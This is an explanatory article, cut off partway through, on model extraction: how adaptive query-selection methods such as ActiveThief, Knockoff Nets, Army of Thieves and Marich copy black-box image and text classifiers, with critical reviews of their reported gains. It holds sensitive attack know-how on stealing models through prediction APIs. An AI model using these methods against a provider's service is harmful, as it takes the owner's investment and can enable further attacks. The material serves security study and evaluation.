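# How adaptive algorithms choose queries to copy a black-box text or image model

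## What model stealing is and why the order of queries matters

In model stealing, or model extraction, someone copies a machine learning model that they can use but cannot see inside. Many companies offer their models as online services. A customer sends an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and gets back the model's output, while the weights and training data stay on the company's servers. Anyone with this access can record the outputs and train a second model on them. The model under attack is called the target model, and the copy is called the substitute model. Each input sent to the target is a query, and the query budget is the total number of queries, including those used to tune and test the substitute.

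*I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), lists "victim", "oracle" and "secret model" among the other names for the target, and "surrogate", "knockoff" and "clone" among those for the substitute. It also links model stealing to active learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm picks the examples that a human expert should label. In model stealing, the target supplies the labels instead. These labels are cheap, but providers charge for queries or cap them per day, so it matters which queries the copier sends.

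### The loop

Most adaptive methods follow the same procedure. It requires a query pool, which is a collection of existing unlabelled inputs such as web photographs if the target classifies images.

1. Draw a first batch from the pool at random, send it to the target and record the answers.
2. Train the substitute on these pairs of input and answer.
3. Run the substitute on every input left in the pool and score each one by how much its answer is likely to teach (often, by how unsure the substitute is about it).
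4. Send the highest-scoring batch, add the answers to the training set and retrain.
5. Go back to step 3 until the budget is spent.

Step 3 uses no queries because it runs only the substitute. This makes the method attractive, but relying on the substitute is also a weakness, because after one small batch it may predict poorly where the target's answers change. To show that adaptive selection helps, a method has to beat a random baseline, which draws every batch at random, on the same query budget.

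*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) notes that a published query budget is usually a limit the researchers set, and that the substitute model may have stopped improving well before reaching it.

### What adaptivity can save

Suppose the target model takes a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and returns "yes" if the number is at or above an unknown threshold and "no" if it is below. The first "yes" can fall on any of the 1,000 numbers, or there may be no "yes" at all, so there are 1,001 possible targets.

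Someone who has to write down all the queries in advance needs to include all 1,000 numbers to be certain of the answer. If the list omits 437, a target whose first "yes" is at 437 and one whose first "yes" is at 438 give the same answers to every query on it. Someone who can wait for each answer starts at 500, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats. This takes only 10 queries, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases.

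That is a hundredfold saving in queries, but much of it comes from requiring the substitute to be right on every number. If it can be wrong on up to 5 of the 1,000 numbers, 90 queries fixed in advance (every eleventh number) are enough, against 7 adaptive ones, and the saving drops to a factor of about 13. Sending queries in batches also reduces the saving. A copier who finds the exact threshold in batches of ten, spreading each batch evenly over the interval that could still contain it, needs three rounds and 28 queries.

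The example is also close to a best case, with one input dimension, one boundary and no noise. Text and image classifiers have boundaries in thousands of dimensions, and there are theoretical limits on how much of the reduction in queries can carry over to them.

### Labels, probabilities and the attacks of 2016

The threshold target returns only its top class, which is called label-only access. Many services return a probability for every class, which is called probability access. The type of access can matter more than the order of the queries.

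Suppose the target is now a logistic regression that returns the probability of "yes" as p = σ(wx + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and w and β are unknown. Applying σ⁻¹ to each answer gives a linear equation, wx + β = σ⁻¹(p). Queries at any two different values of x therefore determine w and β, and the threshold is the value of x where wx + β = 0. Since any two values work, choosing them adaptively doesn't reduce the number of queries. With d input features instead of one, the attack takes d + 1 queries.

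Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this equation-solving attack against commercial prediction services. They trained a digit classifier on Amazon's service, in their own account, then copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds for seven cents. The copy matched the target on every input they tested. Lowd and Meek had already recovered linear classifiers from labels alone in 2005, but most of the literature dates from 2016 onwards.

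They then asked what happens if the service withholds the probabilities. The average number of queries per model, with the agreement reached, went up steeply:

| Target | Probability access | Label-only access |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (100%) | 827 (over 99%) |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 (100%) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 20 units | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (99.16%) |

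For the label-only attacks, Tramèr and colleagues compared uniformly random queries with two adaptive strategies. One is the loop above without a pool. It sends m queries over r rounds, m/r at a time. The first round is random, and each later round picks points along the substitute's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. This was the best of the three strategies for both kinds of logistic regression and for support vector machines with a curved boundary. For neural networks, at the query counts they tried, it gave "little benefit over uniform retraining".

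*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the general claim that using earlier answers to design later queries reduces the number of queries needed. The threshold example shows why one would expect this, but in one of the first direct tests the approach mostly failed for neural networks, the type of model that matters most today. The networks in that test were tiny and worked on survey-style tables, so the result is weak evidence about modern image or text classifiers. Still, it shows that the benefit has to be measured for each kind of target.

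### Copying from labels with almost no data

At about the same time, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attempted a harder task in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their copier receives only labels and starts with just 100 or 150 images, too few to serve as a real pool of queries. The target was a handwritten-digit classifier they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that kept the model hidden from them.

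With no pool to pick from, the method makes new queries by altering old ones. Take an image x and the class Õ(x) that the target returned for it. The substitute also gives that class a score, and because the copier owns the substitute, it is simple to compute for every pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the score. These slopes are one row of the substitute's Jacobian matrix J, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. The new image is

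x′ = x + λ · sgn( J(x)[Õ(x)] ),

which shifts every pixel by a fixed step λ (0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) in the direction that raises the score. The target labels the new images, the copier retrains the substitute on the old and new ones together, and the next round starts from the enlarged set. The reasoning is that where the output changes quickly, the substitute needs more examples to get the target's boundary right.

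Each round doubles the set, so n images become n·2^ρ after ρ rounds, and 100 images become 6,400 queries after six. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues altered only κ randomly drawn images per round after the first σ rounds, for a total of n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With 100 starting images, ten rounds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, that is 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. They also flipped the sign of λ every few rounds, which raised agreement with a digit network after nine rounds from 78.01% to 89.28%. With the query-saving step added, agreement was 82.90%.

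The MetaMind substitutes were poor copies of the target. The one that started from 150 standard test images reached 81.20% accuracy, and the one that started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad reached 67.00%, compared with 94.97% for the target. But their purpose was to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong, and 84.24% of those made with the more accurate substitute also fooled the target.

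The experiment gives limited evidence on whether adaptive queries work better than random ones. The random queries it reports were Gaussian noise, which looks nothing like a digit, and the substitutes failed to learn from them. A comparison with the same number of real digits drawn at random would have been more informative.

### What counts as a good copy

Whether a substitute with 67% accuracy is a success depends on what it is for. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three aims. In the definitions below, f is the target, f̂ is the substitute and y is the correct answer to input x. Task accuracy is the share of test inputs on which f̂(x) = y. Agreement, which the paper calls fidelity, is the share on which f̂(x) = f(x), whether or not that answer is correct. Functional equivalence requires f̂(x) = f(x) on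 every possible input, including inputs that no user would send.

Accuracy and agreement pull apart as soon as the target makes mistakes. Here a target sorts ten emails into spam (S) and legitimate mail (L), and gets the last three wrong:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | S | S | S | S | S | L | L | L | L | L | | |
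| Target | S | S | S | S | S | L | L | S | S | S | 70% | |
| Substitute A | S | S | S | S | S | L | L | S | S | S | 70% | 100% |
| Substitute B | S | S | S | S | S | L | L | L | L | L | 100% | 70% |
| Substitute C | L | L | L | S | S | L | L | L | L | L | 70% | 40% |

Substitute B is the better spam filter but the worse copy. Substitute C has exactly the target's accuracy but gives a different answer on six emails out of ten, so a paper's claim that a copy matches the target's accuracy is only weak evidence that the two agree. The terminology can be confusing, because Tramèr and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" to mean agreement. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found no measure of success that all of them reported.

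Agreement also depends on the inputs used to measure it. The label-only copies of neural networks in the 2016 experiments agreed with their targets on 99.16% of ordinary test data but on 98.24% of points drawn evenly from the whole input space. A copier who only trains on the target's answers may be unable to reach near-perfect agreement. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had the target's full training data and settings, yet the best copy reached only 93.4% agreement.

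Matching the model on every input is far harder still. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks output zero everywhere except in a tiny corner of the input space. That corner is one part in pᵏ of the space, where p is the number of values a feature can take and k grows with the network's width. For 8-bit pixels and k = 3, that is one part in about 16.8 million. Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help against such a network, because every answer is zero until a query happens to land in the corner.

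Which of these measures an owner should watch depends on what the owner fears. One fear is losing the investment in collecting data, finding a design that works and training it, since a copier skips those expenses. A thief who wants free use of the model wants correct answers, so task accuracy is the relevant measure. The law may not help much after a theft because, according to Oliynyk and colleagues, models are currently protected as trade secrets, and a leak ends that protection.

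Another concern is that an attacker will use the copy to develop attacks on the original, as in the MetaMind experiment. Agreement between the copy and the original matters more here, but a mediocre score doesn't prove that the original is safe. When Papernot and colleagues repeated their attack against a traffic-sign classifier, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy produced adversarial examples that fooled the target at least as often as those from substitutes with 71.42% accuracy.

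An attacker can also use the copy to recover training data. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face recognition model by querying it about 20,600 times per person, or some 800,000 times for the 40 people in its training set. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries, then ran the reconstruction on the copy, which required no more queries to the target. They recovered all 40 faces with about a twentieth of the queries to the target, and they could have chosen them all in advance and sent them in a single batch.

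## Choosing the next query from a pool of existing data

In step 3 of the adaptive loop, the algorithm scores every input left in the query pool using a formula called the selection rule. Most selection rules use only the class probabilities that the substitute outputs, so they also work under label-only access.

### Uncertainty

The simplest rules favour inputs on which the substitute is unsure. If it already gives one class a probability of 0.99, the target will probably return that class, and the answer teaches the substitute little. Let p₁, p₂, … be the substitute's class probabilities from highest to lowest. Three measures of uncertainty are common:

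- least confidence, 1 − p₁ (send the highest);
- margin, p₁ − p₂ (send the lowest);
- entropy, −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ (send the highest).

They don't always agree. Take three candidates for a target with three classes:

| Candidate | Substitute's probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| B | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
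| C | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

Margin picks A, where the top two classes are exactly tied and the target's answer will probably break the tie. Entropy and least confidence pick B, where the substitute gives all three classes similar probabilities, so the entropy is close to its three-class maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10. With only two classes, all three measures rank inputs in the same order.

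Entropy can overstate uncertainty when there are many classes. Suppose a substitute with 201 classes assigns a probability of 0.8 to one class and 0.001 to each of the other 200. The entropy is 1.56, more than twice that of an even tie between two classes, although one class is clearly the most likely. Margin and least confidence avoid this by ignoring the long tail of small probabilities, but they also lose any information in it.

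All three can favor inputs that have nothing to do with the target's task, because such inputs can also make the substitute unsure. If the target classifies birds and the pool consists of web photographs, a picture of a teapot may well get a high score.

### Cold starts and redundant batches

Uncertainty is a poor guide at the start, which is known as the cold-start problem. If the target has 256 classes and the first batch is 1,000 random inputs, the substitute has been trained on about four examples per class on average, and on none from some classes. Its probabilities then depend more on its starting weights and which inputs happened to be in that batch than on the target. The substitute also tends to give a class it wasn't trained on a low probability everywhere, so it may confidently assign inputs of that class to another class. The rule will then skip the inputs that would correct the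 mistake.

Choosing queries in batches can also waste many of them on similar inputs. The same substitute scores every input before any answer in the batch comes back, and it gives similar inputs similar outputs and therefore similar scores. If one photograph of a striped fish scores near the top, so do most of the other photographs of striped fish. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 near-copies of candidate B. Entropy ranks all of them above candidate A, so a batch of 1,000 contains only those copies, although a handful of answers might have been enough for the substitute to predict the rest. Sending one input at a time and retraining after each answer would solve this, but a copier with a budget of 20,000 queries would have to train the substitute 20,000 times.

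### Coverage and distance to the boundary

K-center selection deals with redundancy by spreading the queries out. It compares the substitute's output f̂(x) for each input x in the pool with its outputs for the inputs already sent, which are called centres, and picks the input farthest from its nearest centre:

x* = argmax over x in the pool of ( min over centres c of ‖f̂(x) − f̂(c)‖² ).

The chosen input immediately becomes a centre, and the search repeats until the batch is full. The algorithm doesn't need a new answer from the target between choices, because the distances depend only on the substitute.

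In the example, suppose the copier has already sent one input, with the output (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Candidate B is at distance 0 from it, A at 0.14 and C at 0.375, so k-center picks C, which all three uncertainty measures rank last. As this choice shows, k-center finds regions that earlier queries missed, but it can use queries on inputs the substitute already handles well. It also has the cold-start problem, because the distances come from the same half-trained substitute.

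Another family of rules selects inputs close to the substitute's decision boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes and the boundary w·x + b = 0, the distance from x is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so copiers usually estimate the distance with an algorithm called DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around x, steps towards the nearest boundary, and repeats until the predicted class changes. The score is ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the altered input. The copier sends the target the inputs with the lowest scores, without the alterations.

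This rule needs only labels from the target, but it requires inputs that can change by small amounts, so it suits pixels and not words. It is also slow, because DeepFool has to run on every image in the pool in every round. The rule measures the substitute's boundary, which may be far from the target's early on.

### ActiveThief: the rules against random selection

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, tested entropy and k-center on both images and text, and boundary distance on images only. They also combined two of the rules. The combination first collects as many inputs near the boundary as the whole budget allows, then uses k-center to choose a varied batch from among them. (Marich, the subject of the next section, also works in stages, with three filters.)

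The three image targets classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The three text targets classified film reviews as positive or negative (MR and IMDB) and news stories by topic (AG News). The copier had none of this data. The image pool was 120,000 shrunken photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of general images, and the text pool was 89,000 passages from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

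Budgets ranged from 10,000 to 30,000 queries, and the target returned only labels. In each case, 20% of the budget went to validation, 10% to a random first batch, and the remaining 70% to queries the rule chose over ten rounds. With 20,000 queries, that meant 4,000 for validation, 2,000 chosen at random, and ten batches of 1,400. The substitute had the same architecture as the target and was trained from scratch in every round.

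The table shows percentage agreement on the target's own test data for random selection and for k-center, the most consistent single rule. The last column gives the result of sending the whole pool.

| Target | Random, 10,000 | K-center, 10,000 | Random, 20,000 | K-center, 20,000 | Random, 30,000 | K-center, 30,000 | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.64 | 95.80 | 95.90 | 96.47 | 97.36 | 97.95 | 98.54 |
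| CIFAR-10 | 63.75 | 64.20 | 71.38 | 72.97 | 76.82 | 78.26 | 84.99 |
| GTSRB | 67.72 | 70.89 | 79.49 | 83.59 | 83.84 | 85.93 | 93.68 |
| MR | 76.45 | 77.12 | 79.46 | 81.96 | 82.36 | 83.96 | 86.21 |
| IMDB | 71.67 | 77.67 | 74.70 | 80.24 | 79.23 | 82.90 | 86.38 |
| AG News | 74.51 | 75.87 | 82.76 | 84.21 | 84.20 | 85.96 | 90.07 |

On AG News, k-center selection matched random selection with about a third fewer queries (20,000 instead of 30,000). On traffic signs, k-center with 20,000 queries came within a quarter of a point of random selection with 30,000. On CIFAR-10, the reduction in queries was much smaller.

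Pal and colleagues point out that random selection never beat all of the other rules on any dataset. This is a low bar, because the best of several rules will often beat a single random run by luck alone. If one picks the best rule afterwards for each target and budget, the gain over random ranges from 0.2 to 7.1 points and averages 2.5 for both images and text. A copier has to commit to a rule beforehand, though, and the averages for each rule are lower:

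| Rule | Average gain, images | Average gain, text | Times below random (of 15), images | Times below random (of 15), text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.4 points | 1.9 points | 6 | 1 |
| K-center | 1.8 points | 2.1 points | 1 | 1 |
| Boundary distance | 1.3 points | not tested | 2 | not tested |
| Boundary distance, then k-center | 1.8 points | not tested | 2 | not tested |

The combined rule did best in 8 of the 15 image comparisons, but on average it did no better than k-center alone. Entropy, the rule most people would try first, hardly helped with images.

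The noise in these results is large compared with the gains. On IMDB, agreement under random selection fell from 78.79% at 15,000 queries to 74.70% at 20,000, then rose to 80.71% at 25,000. Five thousand extra answers shouldn't make a substitute four points worse, so much of the drop is probably chance. The study's largest gain, 7.1 points for entropy, is measured against that 74.70% result.

Smaller batches also helped less than one would expect from the redundancy problem. Splitting 10,000 queries into 20 rounds instead of 10 raised agreement by 0.94 points on digits and by less than 0.1 on the other two image targets.

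Other factors mattered far more than the selection rule. Seeing the target's probabilities instead of only its labels raised agreement at 10,000 queries from 64.20% to 77.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71% to 86.90% on traffic signs. The traffic-sign figure is higher than any label-only result at 30,000 queries. With a pool of random noise, a substitute trained on the target's answers to 100,000 images agreed with the CIFAR-10 target only 10.62% of the time, about what guessing would give. The main results are for a copier that knows the target's architecture. When the copier guessed the architecture wrong and used the full pool, agreement on traffic signs fell by as much as 8 points.

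The case for these rules is even weaker if the copier wants adversarial examples. On digits, 59.55% of the examples made with the boundary-distance substitute fooled the target, compared with 49.77% for random selection. On traffic signs, the two methods were within half a percentage point, and on CIFAR-10, random selection beat every rule.

### Disagreement among several substitutes

*Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) attributes the large number of queries that earlier attacks needed to the cold start. Its method trains five different substitutes on the same answers and checks where they disagree. One substitute may be uncertain about an image because of its architecture, but if all five give different classes, the answers collected so far evidently don't determine the image's class.

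They tried two scores. Consensus entropy averages the five probability lists and takes the entropy of the average. Label disagreement counts each substitute's top class as a vote and takes the entropy of the vote shares. If all five substitutes give an image the probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the consensus entropy is 1.09, but the vote is unanimous, so the disagreement is 0. If three substitutes give a second image probability 1 for one class and the other two give it probability 1 for another class, both scores are 0.67. Consensus entropy would therefore select the first image, where all five substitutes are uncertain, and label disagreement would select the second, where they disagree.

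Both scores need only labels from the target, but they take five times as many training runs. Label disagreement is also coarse. Five votes can split in only seven ways (5, 4–1, 3–2 and so on), so a pool of a million images has at most seven different scores, and a huge number of images tie.

The targets were classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), Caltech-256 (general objects) and CUBS-200 (200 bird species), all built on ResNet-34, a standard image classification network. The pool was the full 1.2 million ImageNet images. All five substitutes were pretrained, meaning they started from public weights already trained on general data, in this case also ImageNet. The budget was 30,000 label-only queries, with 3,000 used for validation and the rest split into ten batches of 2,700, the first chosen at random.

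Once the query budget was used up, an optional step trained the five substitutes on unqueried images from the pool, using the substitutes' own labels. It included only images that all five placed in the same class with high confidence, and whose predicted class stayed the same when the image was flipped. This raised accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10 but lowered it on Caltech-256, probably because a few easy classes supplied most of the images.

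Agreement before that extra step, in per cent, was as follows:

| Selection | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one substitute | 76.88 | 42.78 | 61.17 | 36.90 |
| Entropy, one substitute | 75.26 | 40.80 | 56.28 | 32.05 |
| K-center, one substitute | 75.71 | 42.77 | 61.19 | 37.68 |
| Consensus entropy, five substitutes | 82.97 | 49.90 | 64.92 | 41.68 |
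| Label disagreement, five substitutes | 83.82 | 47.95 | 66.10 | 36.46 |

Jindal and colleagues claim a gain of at least 3% over the basic versions of earlier attacks. The gap over random selection looks bigger, at around 7 points on CIFAR-10. But the bottom two rows show results for a majority vote of five networks, while the top three show results for a single network, and a vote is usually more accurate than its average member regardless of the training data. The paper doesn't include the fair comparison, which would be a vote of five substitutes trained on random queries.

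The paper also gives the best result for each member, which allows a rough version of that comparison. The ResNet-34 member has the same architecture as the single substitutes. It agreed with the target 75.33% of the time on CIFAR-10, 1.6 points below random selection. On the other three datasets it was 1.6, 0.8 and 2.3 points above. Most of the reported gain therefore seems to come from voting and from stronger networks. On CIFAR-10, one member, an EfficientNet, reached 87.12% by itself, well above the vote of all five.

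The top three rows are also evidence against the older rules. With a pretrained substitute, entropy did worse than random selection on all four targets. K-center matched random selection on two targets, did slightly better on one and did worse on one.

Although the EfficientNet had high agreement with the CIFAR-10 target, only 54.81% of its adversarial examples fooled the target. The ResNet-34 member agreed with the target far less often but had the same architecture, and 97.64% of its adversarial examples fooled the target.

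### Learning which categories to query

The rules so far score one input at a time and rely on the substitute. In *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), the copier instead learns from the target's answers which kinds of image are worth sending.

The method needs a pool with category labels, such as ImageNet's 1,000 categories. (Clustering the images could supply categories instead.) It arranges them in a tree, with broad groups such as "animal" above narrower ones. To choose a query, it starts at the root, draws a branch at random at each level, and ends at a category, from which it takes images. The chance of drawing branch z is

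π(z) = e^H(z) / Σ e^H(z′),

where H(z) is an adjustable preference and the sum runs over z and its siblings. At the outset, every category is equally likely.

After the target answers, the copier computes a reward r and compares it with the recent average r̄. The update, known as the gradient bandit algorithm, is

H(z) ← H(z) + α(r − r̄)(1 − π(z)) for the branch drawn,

H(z′) ← H(z′) − α(r − r̄)π(z′) for each sibling,

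where α is one divided by the number of times the method has drawn z. (The paper prints a plus sign in the second line, apparently a misprint. With two siblings, a plus would move both preferences equally and the method would never learn anything.)

Suppose the branches are birds, dogs and vehicles, each with a preference H of 0, so the method is equally likely to draw any of them. It draws birds for the first time and gets a reward of 0.8, compared with an average of 0.5. The preference for birds rises to 0.2 and the other two fall to −0.1, which raises the chance of drawing birds next time from 33% to 40%.

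Orekondy and colleagues tried three rewards:

- Certainty is the margin between the target's two highest probabilities, and here a large margin is good.
- Diversity is the sum, over all classes, of any excess of the class's probability over its recent average. It keeps the method from sending one category over and over.
- Loss is the cross-entropy between the target's probabilities y and the substitute's ŷ, −Σ yₖ ln ŷₖ, which is large where the substitute gets the target's answer wrong.

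The certainty reward uses the target's probabilities, whereas the uncertainty rules use the copy's. A photograph that a bird classifier labels with high confidence probably shows a bird, while one it is unsure about may show something unrelated, such as a teapot. Orekondy and colleagues also tested a reward for uncertain answers, which did worse because it led the method towards irrelevant images.

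The certainty reward requires the target's class probabilities. If the target returns only its top class, that class effectively has probability 1 and the others 0, so the margin is always 1 and the reward is the same for every query. The method also can't distinguish useful images from useless ones within a category.

Their four targets classified general objects (Caltech256), bird species (CUBS200), indoor scenes (Indoor67) and the severity of diabetic eye disease (Diabetic5). Target and substitute were both pretrained ResNet-34 networks, and the budget was 60,000 queries. They used ImageNet as one pool and 550,000 photographs from a collection called OpenImages as another. A third pool of 2.2 million images combined these two with the training data of all four targets. Task accuracy, in per cent, changed as follows from random to reward-driven selection:

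| Pool | Caltech256 | CUBS200 | Indoor67 | Diabetic5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, including the targets' training data | 76.6 → 82.7 | 68.3 → 74.7 | 68.3 → 76.3 | 48.9 → 48.3 |
| ImageNet | 75.4 → 76.2 | 68.0 → 69.7 | 66.5 → 69.9 | 47.7 → 44.6 |
| OpenImages | 73.6 → 74.2 | 65.6 → 70.1 | 69.9 → 70.2 | 47.0 → 47.7 |
| *Accuracy of the target* | *78.8* | *76.5* | *74.9* | *58.1* |

With the combined pool, the gains on the first three targets are 6 to 8 points. On birds, 10,000 chosen queries did as well as 60,000 random ones, because a random draw of 60,000 from 2.2 million images contains only about 160 of the 6,000 photographs that the bird classifier trained on, while the reward-driven method learns to select them. These figures matter to an owner if the target's training data is public, or if a copier could scrape much the same images from the web.

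With the other two pools, any overlap with the training data is accidental, and the average gain drops to about 1 point. The best speed-up that Orekondy and colleagues highlight for these pools is on birds, where adaptive selection reached 57% accuracy with two-thirds of the queries. They describe the improvement as consistent across targets, but adaptive selection did worse on the eye-disease target in two of the three pools. That target gave confident answers to every image, so the certainty reward carried no information. The adaptive figures also have a small advantage because Orekondy and colleagues used whichever combination of rewards had performed best for each kind of pool.

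The learned preferences also give a rough picture of what the target does, which could be useful to someone measuring exposure. When the target was the bird classifier and the pool was ImageNet, the most preferred categories were goldfinch, house finch, junco and indigo bunting.

Random selection did surprisingly well in the study. For every target except the eye-disease one, it recovered 86% to 96% of the target's accuracy using images from ImageNet and OpenImages, although these pools covered less than half of the general-object classes and at most 1% of the bird species. Pretraining on ImageNet must have helped. Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that describes faces, and estimated that a reasonable copy could cost as little as $30.

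### What later work has changed

These methods are still in use. One of the two attacks in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) is Knockoff Nets with adaptive selection, run through an open-source library. It uses a loss-based reward, which Orekondy and colleagues had tested only in combination with the other two rewards.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, give a better idea of when selection pays. They tabulate 44 attacks on image classifiers, 13 of which choose queries by active learning or by reward, then test a slightly modified version of ActiveThief's selection themselves. Their pool was 45,000 pictures from an image generator, their substitute was a pretrained ResNet-18, and access was label-only. All three targets classified CIFAR-10 images: a small network called SimpleNet, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch and a pretrained ResNet-34.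 The change in agreement compared with random selection, in percentage points, depended strongly on the budget:

| Queries | SimpleNet | ResNet-34 from scratch | Pretrained ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| 5,000 | −0.2 | +3.1 | −2.2 |
| 10,000 | +3.3 | +5.2 | +5.0 |
| 20,000 | +1.2 | +2.6 | +4.5 |

The gains are unreliable below 10,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues attribute this to a cold start, in which the first batch may be too small for the substitute to learn how to rank the remaining data. Selection therefore helps least with small query budgets, when a copier would most want it. The gains also shrink as the budget approaches the size of the pool, because selection then excludes less of the data.

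For both ResNet-34 targets, 10,000 chosen queries gave higher agreement than sending all 45,000 images (78.55% against 77.28%, and 75.61% against 74.00%). If that holds up, part of the benefit comes from leaving out images that make the copy worse. But the random baseline for the pretrained target oddly falls from 72.14% at 5,000 queries to 69.16% at 20,000, which inflates the gains in the last column. As with ActiveThief, a difference of a few points between single runs isn't strong evidence.

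In the same experiments, the choice of pool affected agreement more than the selection method did. For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, 10,000 random queries from the generated images gave 73.40% agreement, and adaptive selection raised that to 78.55%. Random queries from CINIC-10, a harder set of photographs with the same ten classes, gave 84.69%, and random queries from the target's own training data gave 91.01%. An owner who tests a model only with adaptive selection on a poor pool could therefore underestimate by more than 10 percentage points how closely a copy can match it.

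## Marich, an adaptive algorithm tested on both text and images

Most of the selection rules described so far are rules of thumb from active learning that researchers tried on model stealing. Karmakar and Basu (2023) instead designed *Marich* by defining an ideal copy and deriving a formula for choosing queries from that definition. The algorithm approximates the formula with three filters. They tested it under label-only access on several image targets and one text target. In all six setups, its copies had higher average accuracy than those made with random selection or any of four older rules.

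The derivation contains a mistake, so the case for Marich depends on the experiments. They are convincing for substitutes trained from scratch but much less so for pretrained ones.

### The objective

Agreement only compares the top class, so it misses differences in the probabilities. Suppose a target with two classes gives an input the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), substitute A gives it (0.6, 0.4) and substitute B gives it (0.75, 0.25). All three pick the same class, but B is clearly closer to the target than A. The usual measure of that gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

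D(p‖q) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ),

where p is the target's list of probabilities and q the substitute's. It is 0 if the lists are identical and positive otherwise. For A it is 0.226 and for B 0.072, so B is three times closer although both have the same agreement.

Karmakar and Basu call a substitute distributionally equivalent to the target if this divergence is zero for every input distribution. A distribution can put all its weight on a single input, so the two models must give identical probabilities on every input. This is functional equivalence with the added requirement that the probabilities match. Under this definition, distributional equivalence can't be easier to reach than functional equivalence, although Karmakar and Basu end by asking whether it might be.

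The other ideal is maximum-information extraction. The copier chooses the substitute and the query distribution to maximise the mutual information between an input paired with the target's label and the same input paired with the substitute's label. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Because the input appears in both pairs, the mutual information can be high even when the substitute is bad. Suppose the inputs are four equally likely emails. The substitute's pair shows which email it was, and the email determines the target's label even if the substitute's label is wrong. The mutual information is therefore ln 4, or about 1.39, whatever labels the substitute gives.

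Both ideals lead Karmakar and Basu to the same objective, which the copier should make as large as possible:

F = −(average cross-entropy between the target's answers and the substitute's probabilities) + (average entropy of the substitute's probabilities).

Cross-entropy, which Knockoff Nets used as its loss reward, measures the mismatch between the two models. One theorem in the Marich paper states that the KL divergence is at most −F, and another states that the mutual information is at least F. If both theorems held, raising F would push the substitute towards low KL divergence and high mutual information at once.

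### The mistake in the proof

The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the target's probabilities. To get their bound, Karmakar and Basu replace the target's entropy with the substitute's. This is valid only if the substitute's output never has more entropy than the target's. They argue that it doesn't, because the substitute learns from the target's answers and processing data can't add information. That principle doesn't apply here, because the substitute computes its output from the input, not from the target's answer to it. A half-trained substitute is often less certain than the target, so its output has more entropy.

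Suppose the target is certain that an input belongs to the first of two classes. The table shows what happens as the substitute gives that class a higher probability:

| Substitute's probability for the target's class | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual divergence (here equal to the cross-entropy) | 0.693 | 0.357 | 0.248 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Substitute's entropy | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.527 | 0.325 | 0 |
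| Claimed upper bound on the divergence | 0 | −0.254 | −0.278 | −0.220 | 0 |

At 0.7, the claimed upper bound is 0.357 − 0.611 = −0.254, but a divergence can't be negative. The objective F is the bottom row with the sign reversed. A perfect copy and a substitute that guesses at random therefore both score 0, and a substitute that is only about 78% sure scores highest.

This case is common under label-only access. The target model returns a single class for each query, and training treats that class as certain, so the proof's condition fails whenever the substitute is unsure about an input.

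The same example also contradicts the theorem on mutual information. With only one possible input and one possible label, there is no uncertainty, so the mutual information between the two models is 0, but the theorem says it is at least 0.254. The last step of the proof swaps the target and the substitute inside the cross-entropy, which changes its value.

An algorithm can work well without a valid proof behind it, and most of the older rules never had one.

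### The three filters

Karmakar and Basu give a formula that scores each round's possible queries by a mismatch term and an entropy term, which is the familiar entropy rule. The mismatch term has a minus sign in front, so it gives the highest scores to inputs on which the target and the substitute already agree. But in explaining the formula, they write that the copier should send the inputs on which the two models differ most, which makes more sense and is what the algorithm does.

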